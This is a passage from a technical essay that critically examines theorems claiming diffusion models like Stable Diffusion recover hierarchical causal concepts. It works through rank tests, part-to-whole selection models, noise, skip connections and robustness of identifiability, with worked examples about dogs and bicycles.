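If all of this holds, the second half of Theorem 4.4 gives component-wise identifiability, meaning that each learned concept is a relabelling of exactly one true concept in d. It also shows that the patches each concept affects can be recovered. The learned concepts have no names, so someone has to look at the images to find out that, for example, concept 7 is eye colour.

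### Counting the states of a hidden cause

From here on, the learner doesn't use the images. It treats the concepts in d as observed and searches for the higher-level concepts that make them depend on one another. Its main tool is the table of joint probabilities of two concepts.

Let breed be a fair coin flip between two breeds, and let eyes and fur have three shades each: light, medium and dark. In the first breed both the eyes and the fur have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and in the second (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Given the breed, eyes and fur are independent. The probability of light eyes with light fur is therefore ½ · 0.6 · 0.6 + ½ · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.185, and the other cells follow in the same way:

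| | Light fur | Medium fur | Dark fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light eyes | 0.185 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| Medium eyes | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| Dark eyes | 0.060 | 0.105 | 0.185 |

The top and bottom rows add up to (0.245, 0.210, 0.245), which is 7/3 times the middle row, so the determinant is zero. The top two rows are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. If eye and fur colour were independent, all the rows would be proportional and the rank would be 1. If eye colour directly affected fur colour and breed influenced neither, the rank would normally be 3. A rank of 2 therefore points to a hidden variable with two states, even though nobody has observed breed.

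This works because eyes and fur are independent within each breed, so each breed contributes a table of rank 1. The non-negative rank of a table is the smallest number of rank-1 tables with no negative entries that add up to it. *Restricted Hidden Cardinality Constraints in Causal Models* (2021) interprets non-negative rank as a measure of dependence between two variables, with 1 meaning independence.

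Theorem 4.8 extends the idea to groups of variables A and B. A trek is a path that either follows the arrows from one variable to another or links two variables through a common ancestor, for example from eyes up to breed and down to fur. A set of variables separates A from B if it blocks every trek between them. According to the theorem, the non-negative rank of the joint table of A and B equals the fewest joint states of any separating set.

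A and B may share members. For example, suppose all variables are binary, A contains the eyes, ears and tail, and B contains the tail and some details of the coat. If the eyes and ears are connected to the coat details only through a hidden parent, then A and B are separated by the two variables together, the hidden parent and the tail. That parent and the tail have four joint states, so the rank should be 4.

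The theorem needs a further assumption. For example, a third breed could be a cross whose eyes and fur both have the probabilities (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), halfway between the other two. If it makes up half of the dogs and each original breed a quarter, the light-light cell falls to 0.154 and the light-dark cell rises to 0.091, but the outer rows still add up to 7/3 times the middle row. The rank is therefore 2, although breed and the smallest separating set each have three states. Yet the graph satisfies the theorem's stated conditions, because each breed has different probabilities and no accidental independence occurs.

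*Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially the same rank test and states the missing assumption, which is that the probability distributions belonging to different states of a cause are linearly independent. This rules out a breed that is an exact average of two others. *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (2024), which covers nonlinear hierarchies, makes a similar assumption about ranks and argues that violations have probability zero. That is reasonable for exact coincidences, but in a finite sample, a breed that is nearly an average of two others causes the same problem, and near-averages are common.

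Even a correct table needs care, since ordinary rank can be too low. Consider a table with four rows and four columns in which eight cells have probability 1/8 and the rest are empty:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Adding the first and last rows gives the same row as adding the middle two, so the ordinary rank is 3. But a hidden cause would need four states to produce this table, because the cells A1–B1, A2–B3, A3–B2 and A4–B4 must each come from a different state. If one state produced both A1–B1 and A4–B4, for instance, it would also produce A1–B4, which never occurs. The non-negative rank, 4, is the right count, but finding it can take a lot of computation. Kong, Chen and colleagues use ordinary rank in their experiments and report that it works well enough there.

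With real samples, the determinant is never exactly zero, so one needs a statistical test of whether it is close enough to zero. Chen and colleagues simulated hidden variables with three states and observed variables with four. In their most complicated structure, with four hidden and twelve observed variables, their method missed 25% of the hidden variables with 5,000 samples and 8% with 50,000. The rate of false connections between hidden variables fell from 0.40 to 0.05. These results are respectable, but the structure is much smaller than one would expect behind photographs.

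### Building the hierarchy

The search for the whole graph comes from *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Its theory is for linear models, where the rank of the covariance matrix between two groups of variables equals the number of hidden variables between them. The algorithm looks for groups of observed variables whose covariance with all the others has unexpectedly low rank, and places a hidden parent above each group. It then repeats the search one level up, using the children of a hidden variable as stand-ins for it. Kong, Chen and colleagues keep the search but replace the rank test. Their test counts states, so a breed variable with three states first appears as three separate nodes, which the algorithm merges into one variable at the end.

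This works only if every hidden concept with k states has pure children, meaning variables with no other parents, that have at least k + 1 joint states between them. Its other neighbours must also have at least k + 1 joint states. In the example, a rank of 2 is informative because a 3 × 3 table could have had rank 3. A 2 × 2 table can't have a rank above 2, so a binary breed whose only neighbours are a binary eye colour and a binary fur colour is undetectable. The purity requirement can also fail, as when coat length depends on both breed and season.

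The theorem applies only if no hidden concept is part of a triangle, meaning three variables that are all directly connected. Suppose species affects breed, breed affects tail shape, and species also affects tail shape directly. These three concepts form a triangle, so the theorem doesn't apply. I see no reason why real concepts should avoid such triangles. Variables can have common effects, but if two groups of variables jointly cause others, those effects and any variables that separate the two groups must have at least as many states in total as the two groups do.

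Faithfulness, the remaining condition, requires every independence in the data to come from the graph and not from a coincidence. For example, if one breed is more often born grey, its owners might dye just enough of the grey dogs yellow to make each fur colour equally common in all breeds. Breed would then affect fur colour along two routes that cancel out, and the algorithm would find no connection between them. Exact cancellation is unlikely in nature, but it is more likely in a data set whose makers have deliberately balanced it.

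Under these conditions and the earlier ones on degeneracy, twins and maximality, the hierarchy can be recovered by Theorem 4.12, up to two kinds of ambiguity. One concerns redundant layers. A hidden concept may be a pure child of another with the same number of states. If only one cluster of variables depends on it, or if it has only one cluster of siblings, it can't be detected from ranks and is merged into its parent.

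The other ambiguity affects the arrows. The theorem identifies the merged graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Zhang and colleagues explain that two graphs are in the same class if they have the same connections, ignoring direction, and the same colliders between variables that aren't directly connected. Three graphs for the dogs are equivalent in this sense:

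- eyes ← breed → fur
- eyes → breed → fur
- eyes ← breed ← fur

In all three graphs, eyes and fur are dependent, and become independent once the breed is known. Only the collider, eyes → breed ← fur, would make eyes and fur independent, since this theory assumes that nobody selected the pictures by breed. The theorem can therefore establish that breed lies between eyes and fur, but not that breed causes either of them.

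The problem is worse higher in the hierarchy. Kong, Chen and colleagues give an example of a tree with seven higher concepts above eight lowest-level ones. Any of the seven could be the root without changing any independence relation, so the data don't determine which concept is the most abstract. Colliders elsewhere in a graph can determine the direction of some arrows, and intervention would help with the rest. But the ordering from abstract concepts at the top to details at the bottom is partly an assumption of the theory.

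The hierarchy is harder to recover in practice when there are many concepts. With 20 binary concepts in d, a table that sets ten of them against the other ten has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or more than a million cells. With 30, there are over a billion combinations of values, and Theorem 4.4 requires a separate surface for each. Kong, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can need a lot of computation for large graphs because the amount depends on the number of states.

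### Tests on simulated data

Kong, Chen and colleagues tested the method on small artificial graphs. All hidden concepts were binary, and they randomly drew the probabilities of each concept given its parents. To generate x, they assigned each combination of the lowest-level concepts its own Gaussian cloud and cut off the tails to keep the clouds apart. They then identified the clouds with a clustering method from Kivva and colleagues and searched for the hierarchy.

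The score was F1, which combines the share of the learner's arrows that were right (precision) with the share of the true arrows that it found (recall):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Test | Graphs | Input to the learner | Baseline | Baseline F1 | New method F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 9 | continuous x | Kivva and colleagues | 0.63–0.69 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Hierarchy only | 7 | the true values of d | Dong and colleagues | 0.00–0.63 | 0.73–1.00 |

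Each score is an average over at least five random seeds. The new method scores highest on every graph, but neither baseline was built for the task. The baseline from Kivva and colleagues doesn't model higher concepts, so it must miss every arrow that involves one. A method that draws only correct arrows but finds just half of them has an F1 of 0.67, which is about what this baseline achieved. The other baseline assumes linear relations between variables, and these data aren't linear. The comparison does show that the rank test for discrete variables adds something the older methods lack.

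In the second test, three of the seven graphs scored only 0.73 to 0.75. Two of the seven violate the theorem's conditions, so at least one of the low scores came from a graph that meets those conditions. The simulations also follow a variant of the theorem in which every hidden concept has the same known number of states, here two, so they don't test the main theorem, which covers concepts with different and unknown numbers of states.

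The clouds are easier to work with than images because they have clear gaps by construction and few enough combinations for clustering to find them all. The simulations include no photographs or diffusion model, and they support the theorems and the search algorithm only in the setting the researchers designed them for.

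## Recovering concepts when wholes select their parts

If "bicycle" causes wheels, a frame and handlebars, and nothing else connects these parts, a generator drawing a bicycle picks each part separately. It may put small wheels on a large frame or leave the wheels beside it. To avoid this, Kong, Xie and colleagues reverse the causal direction in their December 2025 theory. The parts come first, and they form a bicycle only when arranged correctly. Photographs of bicycles therefore show only correct arrangements.

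The theory has several levels. Captions are at the top and are discrete. Below them come levels of continuous visual concepts, from abstract to detailed, and then the image. Each level is a function of the one below it:

z_l = g_l(z_{l+1})

To generate an image, one goes the other way: draw a caption, then abstract concepts that suit the caption, then parts that suit those concepts, and so on down to the pixels. Each step draws from p(z_{l+1} | z_l), which by Bayes' rule is

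p(parts | whole) = p(parts) · p(whole | parts) / p(whole)

Suppose wheels and frames each come in three equally likely sizes, chosen independently, and only matching sizes make a bicycle. The factor p(whole | parts) is 1 for three of the nine combinations and 0 for the other six. Among bicycles, wheel size therefore determines frame size.

A top-down graph can reproduce this dependence with extra arrows between the parts. If ten parts all depend on one another, it needs 10 arrows from the whole and 45 among the parts, while the selection graph needs 10 in total. Kong, Xie and colleagues prefer the smaller graph because of causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data.

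The number of arrows is a crude measure of simplicity, though. If each of the ten parts has two states, the selection rule may need a separate probability for each of 1,024 arrangements, which is about as many numbers as it takes to list how often each arrangement occurs among bicycles. Another top-down graph has almost as few arrows. It places a hidden cause, "size", between "bicycle" and the ten parts, for a total of 11 arrows. In the example with three sizes, this graph produces exactly the same photographs. Minimality therefore favours selection over a graph with many arrows within a level, but barely favours it over a graph with one extra cause.

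### The conditions and the theorem

The theorem depends on Condition 4.2, which has four items:

- Informativeness: at every level, the concepts plus some independent noise determine the image through a smooth function with a smooth inverse. Anyone with the image could therefore, in principle, read off the exact value of every concept.
- Smooth density: the distribution of each level given the level above has a smooth density, so one can take its derivatives.
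- Sufficient variability: different values of a whole shift the distribution of its parts in sufficiently different ways. If the whole has n parts, then at every setting of the parts there must be n + 1 values of the whole, z_0 to z_n, for which the n vectors w(z_k) − w(z_0) are linearly independent. Here w(z) is the gradient of log p(parts | z) with respect to the parts.
- Sparse connectivity: for each part, there is some set of wholes that have this part in common and no other.

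Theorem 4.3 assumes that the true model meets all four conditions, and that a learned model meets the first two, generates the same images, and gives no whole more parts than it has in the true model. Under these assumptions, the concepts at every level are component-wise identifiable.

A learner could meet the limit on the number of parts without knowing the true number. The proof also shows that a model that fits the data can't use fewer parts than the true number, so the learner could apply minimality and choose the fitting model with the fewest parts.

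The theorem as stated requires only that the two models agree on p(x), the overall distribution of images, but the proof begins by equating their p(x | u) for every caption u. A learner therefore needs captioned images and must match the distribution of images for each caption, whereas the earlier theory of Kong, Chen and colleagues works from unlabelled images.

### From captions to single parts

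The proof treats the caption as an auxiliary variable. Let c be the block of n parts that one caption variable u affects, and let v be everything else behind the image. The learned model has its own versions, ĉ and v̂. Since both models fit the images for every caption, one can subtract the log-density under a reference caption u_0 from the log-density under u. The terms for v and for the stretching of space cancel, as in nonlinear ICA, which leaves

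log p(c | u) − log p(c | u_0) = log p̂(ĉ | u) − log p̂(ĉ | u_0)

Now change one learned variable outside the block, v̂_j. The right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too:

Σ_i ∂/∂c_i [log p(c | u) − log p(c | u_0)] · ∂c_i/∂v̂_j = 0

With n further captions there are n such equations for the n unknown derivatives ∂c_i/∂v̂_j. Sufficient variability makes the equations independent, so all the derivatives are zero. The true block therefore depends only on the learned block. The limit on the number of parts makes the two blocks the same size, and the map between them is invertible. So far this shows only block-wise identifiability, so wheels and frame may still be mixed together.

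The lemma behind this step assumes that everything outside the block is independent of the block. Overlapping wholes violate this. If one whole selects frames that fit the wheels and another selects handlebars that fit the frame, the handlebars depend on the frame, which is inside the first block. The selection formula makes the assumption unnecessary. With the other caption variables held fixed, changing u changes only the factor p(u | c), and the other factors cancel in the difference whether or not they are independent of the block. In a top-down graph with arrows between the parts, the difference could also involve other parts that act on the affected ones, and the block would grow. This is a better argument for selection than the number of arrows.

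To isolate single parts, the proof looks at where blocks overlap. Take three kinds of object:

- an exercise bike, with a frame and handlebars
- a scooter, with wheels and handlebars
- a unicycle, with a wheel and a frame

Varying the captions for exercise bikes reveals a block of two variables, and so does varying those for scooters. Varying both reveals three variables, so the blocks share one (2 + 2 − 3 = 1). The true handlebars depend only on the learned exercise-bike block and also only on the learned scooter block, so they depend only on the learned variable the two blocks share. The other two overlaps isolate the frame and the wheels. If the collection had contained only ordinary bicycles, the learner would have found a single block of three variables.

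The proof then repeats this argument one level down. The wheels, now known up to relabelling, replace the caption in helping to identify the spokes, rims and tyres.

### What the captions have to vary

A caption variable that records only whether there is a bicycle has two values, which is enough to identify one part. Identifying three parts requires at least four values, such as "no bicycle", "road bike", "mountain bike" and "folding bike", and these must shift the parts in three independent directions. Suppose the log-odds of each bicycle caption against "no bicycle" are a weighted sum of the three parts' values. Each vector in the variability condition is then that caption's list of weights. If the list for folding bikes is the average of the other two, the condition fails, however many photographs of folding bikes there are. For a word like "dog", with perhaps 20 visual concepts directly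 below it, the caption variable needs at least 21 values that shift those concepts in 20 independent directions.

The condition applies at every setting of the parts, so a frame long enough for two riders would have to appear, at least rarely, under several captions other than "tandem". Selection therefore has to be soft, making unusual combinations rare instead of impossible. This conflicts with the motivating picture, in which the data contain only arrangements that pass selection.

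Kong, Xie and colleagues use knights and horses to explain sparse connectivity. If every caption that involves a knight also involves a horse, each overlap that contains one contains the other, and the proof can't separate them. If the two are also perfectly correlated, their joint distribution has no smooth density. Pictures of knights on foot and riderless horses, with matching captions, would solve both problems.

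Some experimental evidence about this kind of data comes from *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025), which trained small diffusion models on pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". There were 54 combinations, with 1,000 images each. When the training captions specified fewer than two of the four attributes, the models produced the requested combination less than 30% of the time on average. With ordinary prompts, their accuracy on attributes missing from the training captions was about chance.

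In another experiment, the rear shape in the training images was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts then failed to produce blue squares or red circles at the back. Adding some blue shapes that weren't circles quickly enabled the model to produce more of them, and tended to help with circles of other colours too. Few such images may be enough, since when the researchers made single concepts rarer, accuracy fell sharply only once a concept appeared in less than about 1% of the training set.

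These results mostly fit the advice about knights and horses. However, even when blue and circle were completely tied, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues could often separate them by adding a vector to the encoded prompt. That doesn't contradict the theorem, since its conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The test was also easier than the case of the knights, because front shapes still combined blue with squares and triangles, and the researchers had fitted each vector to example images of the combination they wanted.

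### Below the first level

The argument from captions to the first level of concepts is sound, given its assumptions. The next step has a more basic problem: the conditions contradict each other.

By informativeness, the image exactly determines a first-level concept, such as a bicycle's style. But in the order of generation, the style influences the image only through the parts one level below it. Once the parts are known, the rest of the image carries no further information about the style, so the parts alone must determine it, consistent with the noise-free rule z_l = g_l(z_{l+1}). Each setting of the parts therefore occurs under exactly one style. Sufficient variability requires each setting to occur under at least two, so no hierarchy with two or more levels of visual concepts can meet Condition 4.2 as written.

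The first level avoids this problem only because the proof never needs the image to determine the caption. Condition 4.2 requires that it does, but the first-level result holds without this requirement. Lower levels do need it, because the learner has to read each level from the image to use it as the next auxiliary variable.

Adding noise to the selection rule doesn't help much. Suppose the style is a + b plus normal noise with variance s², where a and b describe two parts. The vectors in the variability condition are then

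w(z_k) − w(z_0) = (z_k − z_0)/s² · (1, 1)

The vectors all lie on one line, but recovering two parts requires two independent directions. This problem arises whenever the whole is a smooth score of its parts plus independent noise, because every vector is then a multiple of the score's gradient. To make the parts recoverable, the whole would have to depend on them in several separate ways. For instance, one part might shift the whole's average and another its spread. Even then, nobody could read the whole's exact value from the image.

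Kong, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not always hold, and find work on approximate identifiability encouraging. An approximate identifiability theorem might cover images that almost determine each concept. It would have to show how errors grow from one level to the next, which Theorem 4.3 does not do.

Even if such a repair exists, a failure at one level would still spread to the levels below. For example, suppose "knight" selects armour and outline, and "horse" selects mane and outline. If the learner has separated knight from horse, the two blocks overlap in the outline, which is then identified. If it has learned two mixtures of them instead, changing either mixture generally affects all three details, and the learner finds a single block of armour, mane and outline. This proof only works from higher levels to lower ones, though a cleverer proof might use the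 sparse connections below to separate the two concepts above.

### One network, two directions

The researchers offer both theories as interpretations of Stable Diffusion 1.4, although their causal arrows point in opposite directions. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) add a third version, which keeps the continuous concepts but reverses the arrows again.

| | Kong, Chen and colleagues | Kong, Xie and colleagues, *Beyond the Black Box* | *Learning by Analogy* |
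|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | abstract to detailed | part to whole | abstract to detailed |
| Visual concepts | discrete | continuous | continuous |
| Needs captions | no | yes | yes |
| Details, once the concepts above them are known | independent | usually dependent | independent |
| Concepts that the image must determine | the lowest level | every level | every level |
| Diffusion model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |

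Whether concepts are discrete or continuous matters as much as the arrows. The first theorem needs gaps between the images that belong to different concepts, while the second takes derivatives with respect to concepts that vary smoothly. A concept such as eye shape can't meet both requirements, so evidence that it satisfies one theorem's assumptions is evidence that the other theorem does not apply to it.

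The first theory has the advantage of requiring only the lowest-level concepts to be readable from the image. A higher concept such as breed can remain uncertain in any given picture, because the learner infers it from statistics over many pictures. *Learning by Analogy* requires every level to be readable and the same details to occur under many settings of the level above. These two requirements lead to the same contradiction as in Theorem 4.3.

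Neither theorem establishes the direction of the arrows. The first recovers the arrows only up to an equivalence class, which often leaves their direction open. Theorem 4.3 assumes only that generation runs from captions down to pixels, and by Bayes' rule, either kind of graph can produce the resulting probabilities. The researchers assumed the part-to-whole direction, and the data could not have shown it to be wrong. Even if both theorems applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, they would show at most which concepts are connected, so a claim to have identified the model's causal structure would need separate evidence about direction.

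The table suggests testing whether wheel size still predicts frame size among bicycles with the same higher-level concepts. If it does, the simple top-down graph is wrong. But *Learning by Analogy* mentions the option of adding more levels, and a hidden "size" variable could explain the correlation. So the test can rule out a particular top-down graph, but not top-down graphs in general.

Interventions are a more direct test. If wholes are effects of their parts, setting a whole from outside should not change the parts. But when Kong, Xie and colleagues strengthened a "full face" feature in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a cat's facial structure and fur changed, as a top-down graph predicts. It is reasonable to reply that the edit only makes the network draw new parts to suit a new whole, as in the order of generation, but then the edit doesn't test the part-to-whole arrows.

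A later paper comes close to treating the direction of the arrows as a convention. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a selection hierarchy with discrete variables to language model reasoning. They explain that they draw the arrows "in the identification direction", from details to summaries, while generation runs from the top down. This is a good way to organise a proof, but it gives no reason to expect that intervening on a detail would change the whole and not the reverse.

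*Learning by Analogy* makes practical use of its hierarchy. It proposes that a model that has seen peacocks, but has seen only chickens eat rice, could draw a peacock eating rice by reusing the way a beak meets rice. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with general descriptions at high noise and local ones at low noise, and added a penalty on overlap between the regions that different descriptions affect. The score on DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 detailed prompts, rose from 63.2 to 79.3. But they had also replaced the text encoder, and an earlier system with the same new encoder had already scored 74.9. Removing the penalty slightly improved the scores for objects and for relations between them. The gain is useful for generating images, but it is little evidence that the concepts are identified and no evidence about the direction of the causal arrows.

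Other theorems recover the arrows under different assumptions. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, describes a result for nonlinear top-down hierarchies in which every hidden variable has at least two pure children and no sibling acts on another, even indirectly. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows hidden variables to act on one another freely and uses differences between environments to recover the whole graph, including the directions. Its theorem assumes that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Its guarantee about the variables themselves is weaker, since a learned variable may still be a mixture of the true one and certain direct causes of it.

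## From a theorem about data to a trained network

Both theorems conclude that any model that fits the images and obeys certain constraints contains the true concepts. To apply this to Stable Diffusion, one has to say which part of the network holds the concepts and show that the constraints hold there. Kong, Chen and colleagues interpret part of the network as holding the concepts, but leave open whether it satisfies the constraints.

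### Each denoiser as an autoencoder

A denoising autoencoder receives a spoiled input, turns it into an internal representation, and rebuilds the clean version from that. Such representations often capture meaningful content. Kong, Chen and colleagues view a diffusion network as a series of these autoencoders, one for each noise level t:

z_t = encoder_t(noisy code), and then clean code ≈ decoder_t(z_t, caption)

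Heavy noise destroys the texture of sand and the shape of waves but may leave a beach and a sunrise recognisable. The concepts the encoder can still extract should therefore be abstract, so z_t represents concepts at one level of the hierarchy, and more noise means a higher level. The encoder's output is continuous but the theory's concepts are discrete, so the researchers treat z_t as a combination of vectors, one for each concept present, much as language models represent words by vectors.

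Kong, Xie and colleagues adopt this picture with a small change. In their version, each step makes a noisy image slightly less noisy, which corresponds to moving one level down from abstract concepts toward detailed ones.

Neither theorem includes noise levels, so the link to a trained network rests on analogy. Kong, Chen and colleagues write that their theory "does not directly translate to guarantees for LD" (latent diffusion), and that a guarantee would need nontrivial assumptions. Those assumptions would have to cover the differences between the theoretical picture and a real network.

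### What the training loss leaves open

Suppose one network's encoder computes two numbers, e for eye colour and f for fur colour, and its decoder generates an image of a dog from them. A second network's encoder computes e + f and e − f, and its decoder recovers e as half their sum and f as half their difference, then generates the same image. The two networks give the same output for every noisy image, so they have the same loss on any data set. But raising the first number changes only the eyes in the first network, while it changes both the eyes and the fur in the second.

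Architecture and training might still favour one of them. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each activation separately, which makes some mixings harder to undo than others. But someone would have to show that this favours the true concepts, and the loss gives no reason to expect it.

The part-to-whole theorem excludes unwanted mixings partly by limiting the graph so that no whole has more parts than it has in the true model. Ordinary diffusion training imposes no such limit. Kong, Chen and colleagues suggest that a sparsity constraint on the decoder could help. Kong, Xie and colleagues apply a sparse autoencoder after training that keeps only K features active, which they describe as approximating the theorem's condition.

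Limiting the number of active features is different from limiting the number of connections between features. A "bicycle" feature could be active with only nine others in any one photograph, but a different nine each time, and so be connected to hundreds. A crowded street might contain 40 objects with three parts each, which would make 160 variables active at once even though the graph is very sparse. Kong, Xie and colleagues found about 280 different features across 1,000 samples when they counted only the top feature in each, and about 1,400 when they counted the top ten. Having few active features per picture therefore leaves room for many connections.

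In the experiments, a smaller K did produce a graph with fewer connections, so a small K and a sparse graph may go together in practice. But the theorem's limit depends on the true number of parts, which nobody knows for photographs. The sparse autoencoder also leaves the generator unchanged. It gives a sparse description of a network that learned to fit the images without a sparsity constraint, whereas the theorem is about a single model that fits the images and satisfies the constraint.

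### Ways around the bottleneck

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the U-Net's narrowest layer has fewer positions than the input but five times as many numbers. For an image of 512 × 512 pixels, the noisy input code contains 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, and the narrowest layer contains 8 × 8 × 1,280 = 81,920. The layer's size alone therefore doesn't force the network to discard anything, although the autoencoder picture suggests that the network has to compress the image and so keeps only what matters.

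Skip connections are a further problem for treating the narrowest layer as the encoder's output, because they let information bypass that layer. Some of the skipped activations come from the network's first layers and can carry almost the raw input. Stable Diffusion 1.4 needs this detail because it predicts the noise, which has a separate random value for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent. If the encoder's output includes the skipped activations, it contains a great deal that isn't a concept. If it excludes them, the concepts may be divided between the bottleneck and the skip connections.

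In the formula above, the caption enters only at the decoder, but the real U-Net has cross-attention layers in both halves. So at high noise, a trace of "dog" in z_t may come from the prompt rather than the picture. Guidance adds another problem because it makes one prediction with the caption and one without. The two predictions involve different activations, and the theory gives no rule for choosing between them.

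The sparse features of Kong, Xie and colleagues form a 64 × 64 grid, which matches the resolution of the U-Net's outermost layers, where the argument from compression is weak. They also study Flux, a transformer with no U-Net bottleneck. A useful experiment would exchange the bottleneck and skip activations separately between two pictures that differ in a single concept. This would show which route carries breed and which carries eye colour, and whether the answer changes with the noise level.

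### Noisy images overlap

The theorem about discrete concepts needs gaps between the images that belong to different concepts, and noise fills every gap. As Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, explain, the density of noisy images is the density of clean images blurred by a normal distribution:

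p_σ(y) = ∫ g_σ(y − x) p(x) dx

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and g_σ is its density, which is positive everywhere. For a simple case, let an "image" be a single number, −1 for a husky and +1 for a Labrador, with both breeds equally common. The best possible guess at the breed from the noisy number is wrong 0.003% of the time at σ = 0.25, 16% at σ = 1 and 31% at σ = 2.

Someone who knew the exact distribution of noisy images could still undo the blur mathematically, recover the distribution of clean images and apply the theorem to that. But an encoder receives one noisy image at a time. If it receives 0.5 at σ = 1, the dog is a Labrador with a probability of 73%, and the best estimate of the clean image is 0.46, which matches neither breed. The most that z_t can contain about the breed is this probability, which depends on the random noise as well as on the dog. Component-wise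 identifiability requires an invertible function of the true variable, and no encoder can compute one for a concept that the noisy image leaves uncertain.

A fair reply is that abstract concepts are supposed to be the ones that survive heavy noise. The argument then depends on measurements of which concepts survive, and the theorem doesn't provide those.

### A continuous code in place of a discrete one

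Kong, Chen and colleagues also rely on the autoencoder that runs before the U-Net. They assume that it is the vector-quantised version, which has a finite codebook, and that its code keeps the lowest-level concepts and discards the continuous attributes.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't work this way. Its developers' published configuration specifies the continuous autoencoder from Rombach and colleagues, with four real numbers in each cell and no codebook, so even the lowest level of the network's input isn't discrete.

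A codebook wouldn't help much anyway. The autoencoder returns a nearly identical picture, so its code has to preserve the size of the dog, the lighting and the camera angle, which the theory counts as continuous attributes. Each cell also covers only about 8 × 8 pixels of the picture, so it is more likely to describe fur texture than an ear. The continuous code is not a problem for Kong, Xie and colleagues, because their visual concepts are continuous.

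### Fitting the data almost perfectly

Even if all these gaps could be closed, a trained network would fit the distribution of images only approximately, whereas the theorems assume an exact fit. One would like to know that a nearly perfect fit gives nearly correct concepts.

This can fail even in a simpler setting, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove. They study classifiers and language models that choose an answer y for an input x with probability

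p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the network's last representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the answer. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors vary enough, then one representation is a linear transformation of the other.

To show that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee linearly equivalent representations, the researchers build two models that arrange the same clusters of inputs in different orders. Cats might lie between dogs and horses in one model and between ships and trucks in the other. When the answer vectors are long, both models put almost all the probability on the same answer, so their outputs nearly agree, but no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models, a standard measure of how much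 two distributions differ, from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation of their representations, which is 1 when they are linearly equivalent, never rose above 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not nearly the same. In simulated tasks, however, wider networks learned more similar representations. Models that are close under a stricter measure of distance are also guaranteed to have similar representations.

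These results don't transfer directly to diffusion models, which output denoised images rather than probabilities over a list of answers. They also concern a network's last representation, while the U-Net's bottleneck is an intermediate layer, and Nielsen and colleagues call identifiability for intermediate layers an open problem. But diffusion models likely share the underlying weakness that two representations can differ in cases that barely affect the loss. If a combination of concepts occurs in one of 10,000 images, and a model's error on those images is twice the usual, its average loss rises by only 0.01%. The theorem about wholes and parts relies on such rare combinations to separate concepts.

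Under other assumptions, small violations do little damage. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, study independent, non-normal factors and a mixing function that is close to a local isometry. A local isometry preserves small distances: changing any factor by a small amount moves the image by the same amount, and different factors move it in perpendicular directions. Let Θ measure how far the mixing function is from this ideal. Then there is a way to recover the factors with

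MCC ≥ 1 − C·Θ²

where C depends on the factors' distribution and other details of the problem. Halving a small departure from isometry therefore cuts the guaranteed maximum loss in MCC to a quarter.

Kong, Xie and colleagues find this result encouraging, but its setting is very different from theirs. It requires independent factors, while the concepts in a hierarchy depend on one another. It also excludes factors whose possible values fall into separate pieces, such as discrete concepts. Isometry is implausible for photographs, because a change in eye colour affects many more pixels in a close-up than in a distant shot. Of the models that fit the data, the guarantee covers only the one whose mixing is closest to an isometry, with linear ICA applied afterwards. Diffusion training doesn't search for that model.

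Buchholz and Schölkopf also explain why some identifiability theorems are brittle. For example, a theorem may exclude wrong solutions by allowing only piecewise linear mixing functions, but these can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including the wrong solutions. In a small experiment, they mixed two normally distributed factors with a piecewise linear function that rotates points by an angle depending on their distance from the centre. In theory, the data determine this function up to a linear transformation. But when they started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, training moved it to a plain rotation that fitted about as well. The theorem was correct, but the training signal was too weak to overcome the autoencoder's bias toward simple functions.

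### Why separately trained networks draw the same picture

More hopefully, diffusion models trained separately often produce almost the same image from the same starting noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of U-Nets on sets of faces that had no images in common. With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training images, but with 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any in either set.

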